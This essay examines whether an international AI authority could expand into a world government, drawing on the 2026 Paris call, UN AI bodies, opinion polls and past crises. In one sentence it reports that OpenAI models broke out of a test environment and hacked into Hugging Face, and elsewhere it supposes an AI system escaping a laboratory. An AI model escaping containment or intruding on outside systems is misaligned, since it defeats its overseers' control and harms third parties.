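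The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories of the Paris text: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the September call. They may have found the Paris text easier to sign because it left the power with them, though France also had a host's usual reason to sign. Germany signed the September call but is not on the Dutch list.

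The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. That is a fair complaint from anyone who wants dangerous models stopped, but it should reassure people who fear a world state, since no foreign official could order the shutdowns that the companies promised to make possible.

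Governments published different versions of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments and calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The word has no legal effect in a declaration, but verification is the first thing an AI authority would need permission to do.

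Governments agree to joint statements about AI safety much more readily than they consent to an authority. The United States and China were among the 29 signatories of the 2023 Bletchley declaration, according to Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. Three years later, neither supported even a call to explore an institution.

### The bodies the UN already has

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. Both mandates exclude military AI.

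The panel can still influence governments. Aguirre reports that on the day of the September call, it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling." But the closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists have assessed the evidence since 1988 without gaining any power to set a country's emissions. An advisory panel on AI would probably not gain binding power over governments either.

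France organised a Security Council session on AI for 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of the developer platform Hugging Face called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. Ernst Haas expected companies to lobby a new international centre for uniform rules, but these companies were lobbying before the centre existed. Hallas notes that the September call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body. The companies may be sincerely worried, but common standards would also suit large firms that can afford to meet them.

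Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, went much further, calling for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous research. But he addressed these demands to "every country," so even a campaigner who thinks the situation is desperate was asking national governments to use their own powers.

Other plans also rely on national governments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a "technology stability" body, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates rules for banks, but its members have to put them into national law. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The G20 has no treaty or permanent staff, so the agreement would need someone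 else to carry it out.

### What people tell pollsters

Governments may be more cautious than their citizens. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli ran a survey experiment in 17 countries, published in 2024, in which different people read different descriptions of a world government. A democratic world government that dealt only with global issues had majority support in every country except the United States.

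This result supports both sides of the argument. People seem readier to accept a limited world body than an unlimited one, which suggests that they would object if they noticed an AI authority expanding beyond its mandate. But the authority's founders would describe it as limited, so people who agreed to it on that basis would have helped create a body that might not stay limited.

Other surveys show that answers depend heavily on the question. Gallup asked Americans in 1946 about a UN with military power. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, surveyed more than 8,000 people in eight countries in 2017. Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled about 2,400 American adults in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 in 2025.

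| Survey | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1946 | Making the UN a world government that controls all armed forces, including America's | 54% for, 24% against |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2017 | A new global organisation that could enforce decisions about global risks | About 70% thought it might be time for one |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2017 | Their own country giving up some sovereignty to make that happen | Nearly 60% willing |
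| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Regulating AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | 70% for, 21% against |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

In the 2017 survey, support fell by about ten points once people had to consider what their own country would give up. In the 2023 survey, a familiar kind of regulator was much more popular than a pause. The 64 percent in the last row combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. Those two groups would disagree about how long an AI authority should exist.

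None of the AI questions in the table mentions an international body or foreign inspectors in an American data centre. Majority support for regulating AI is therefore weak evidence of majority support for an AI authority. The sponsors also have their own views, which may affect which questions they ask but do not make their figures wrong.

A year after the most destructive war in history, a majority answered yes to the Gallup question, even though its wording made the sacrifice clear. The governments of the time still did not create what the question proposed. Public support may make it easier for leaders to hand over power, but it has not forced them to.

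### Would a disaster change the answer?

The record so far supports the view that an AI authority is unlikely to grow into a world state, because the great powers can refuse to let it. Without the United States and China, the authority would have little access to the companies that build frontier models. If they did join, either could refuse to ratify an extension of the mandate, withhold its money or leave, as the United States has left other organisations.

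The summer of 2026 was a small test of how governments react to AI incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents. By late November governments had responded with two non-binding declarations and a bilateral incident channel, but had given no international body the power to compel anyone.

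This record covers only a few months, though, and much of the American position comes from one president, whose term ends in January 2029. It also includes no AI disaster. An incident that killed thousands, or shut down hospitals and banks across a continent, could make governments accept within weeks what they had refused for years. On this view, the danger is that an authority would gain power hastily rather than gradually. Leaders under pressure would write broad rules because they did not yet understand what had gone wrong, and few would want to be the one who relaxed them later.

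Earlier crises give this argument some support, but less than one might expect.

| Crisis | International response |
|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | The plan for a strong authority failed, and a weak agency followed in 1957 |
| Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Stronger inspections, mostly with each state's consent |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | The Security Council bound every state within seventeen days |
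| Financial crisis of 2008 | The Financial Stability Board, which cannot bind its members |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2020 | A pandemic agreement in 2025 that denies the WHO power over national policy |

Covid-19 is the case hardest to reconcile with the idea that fear leads to world government. It killed millions of people and affected every country, yet governments took more than five years to adopt an agreement. They included a provision that nothing in it lets the WHO's secretariat order lockdowns or vaccinations. National governments took sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, which shows that a crisis can make states much more powerful without transferring any of that power to an international body.

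The response in 2001 was different partly because the attackers were a private group that all five permanent members of the Security Council opposed. The response to an AI disaster could also depend as much on who or what caused it as on how many people it harmed. The situation might resemble 2001 if criminals caused the disaster, or if a system escaped from a laboratory and harmed both Americans and Chinese. If a Chinese military system disabled the American power grid, the US government would be more likely to treat it as an attack than as a reason to build a shared authority.

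If the chance of a severe AI incident is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 40 percent. If one such crisis in five leads to broad international powers, as in the table, the chance of getting them this way within those ten years is about 8 percent. This rough estimate is very uncertain because the 5 percent is invented and the one-in-five rate comes from only five hand-picked crises.

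Even the powers taken in 2001 fell far short of a world state. Powers taken after an AI disaster might reach further, because the tools for limited inspection are not ready and governments that wanted controls within a month would have to use intrusive methods.

Governments could agree on emergency powers while they are calm. They could list what an authority may do in the first weeks after a disaster and let those powers lapse unless most members vote to renew them. Members could still keep renewing them, as the Security Council has done with its 2004 committee, but frightened governments would at least start from a text written with limits in mind.
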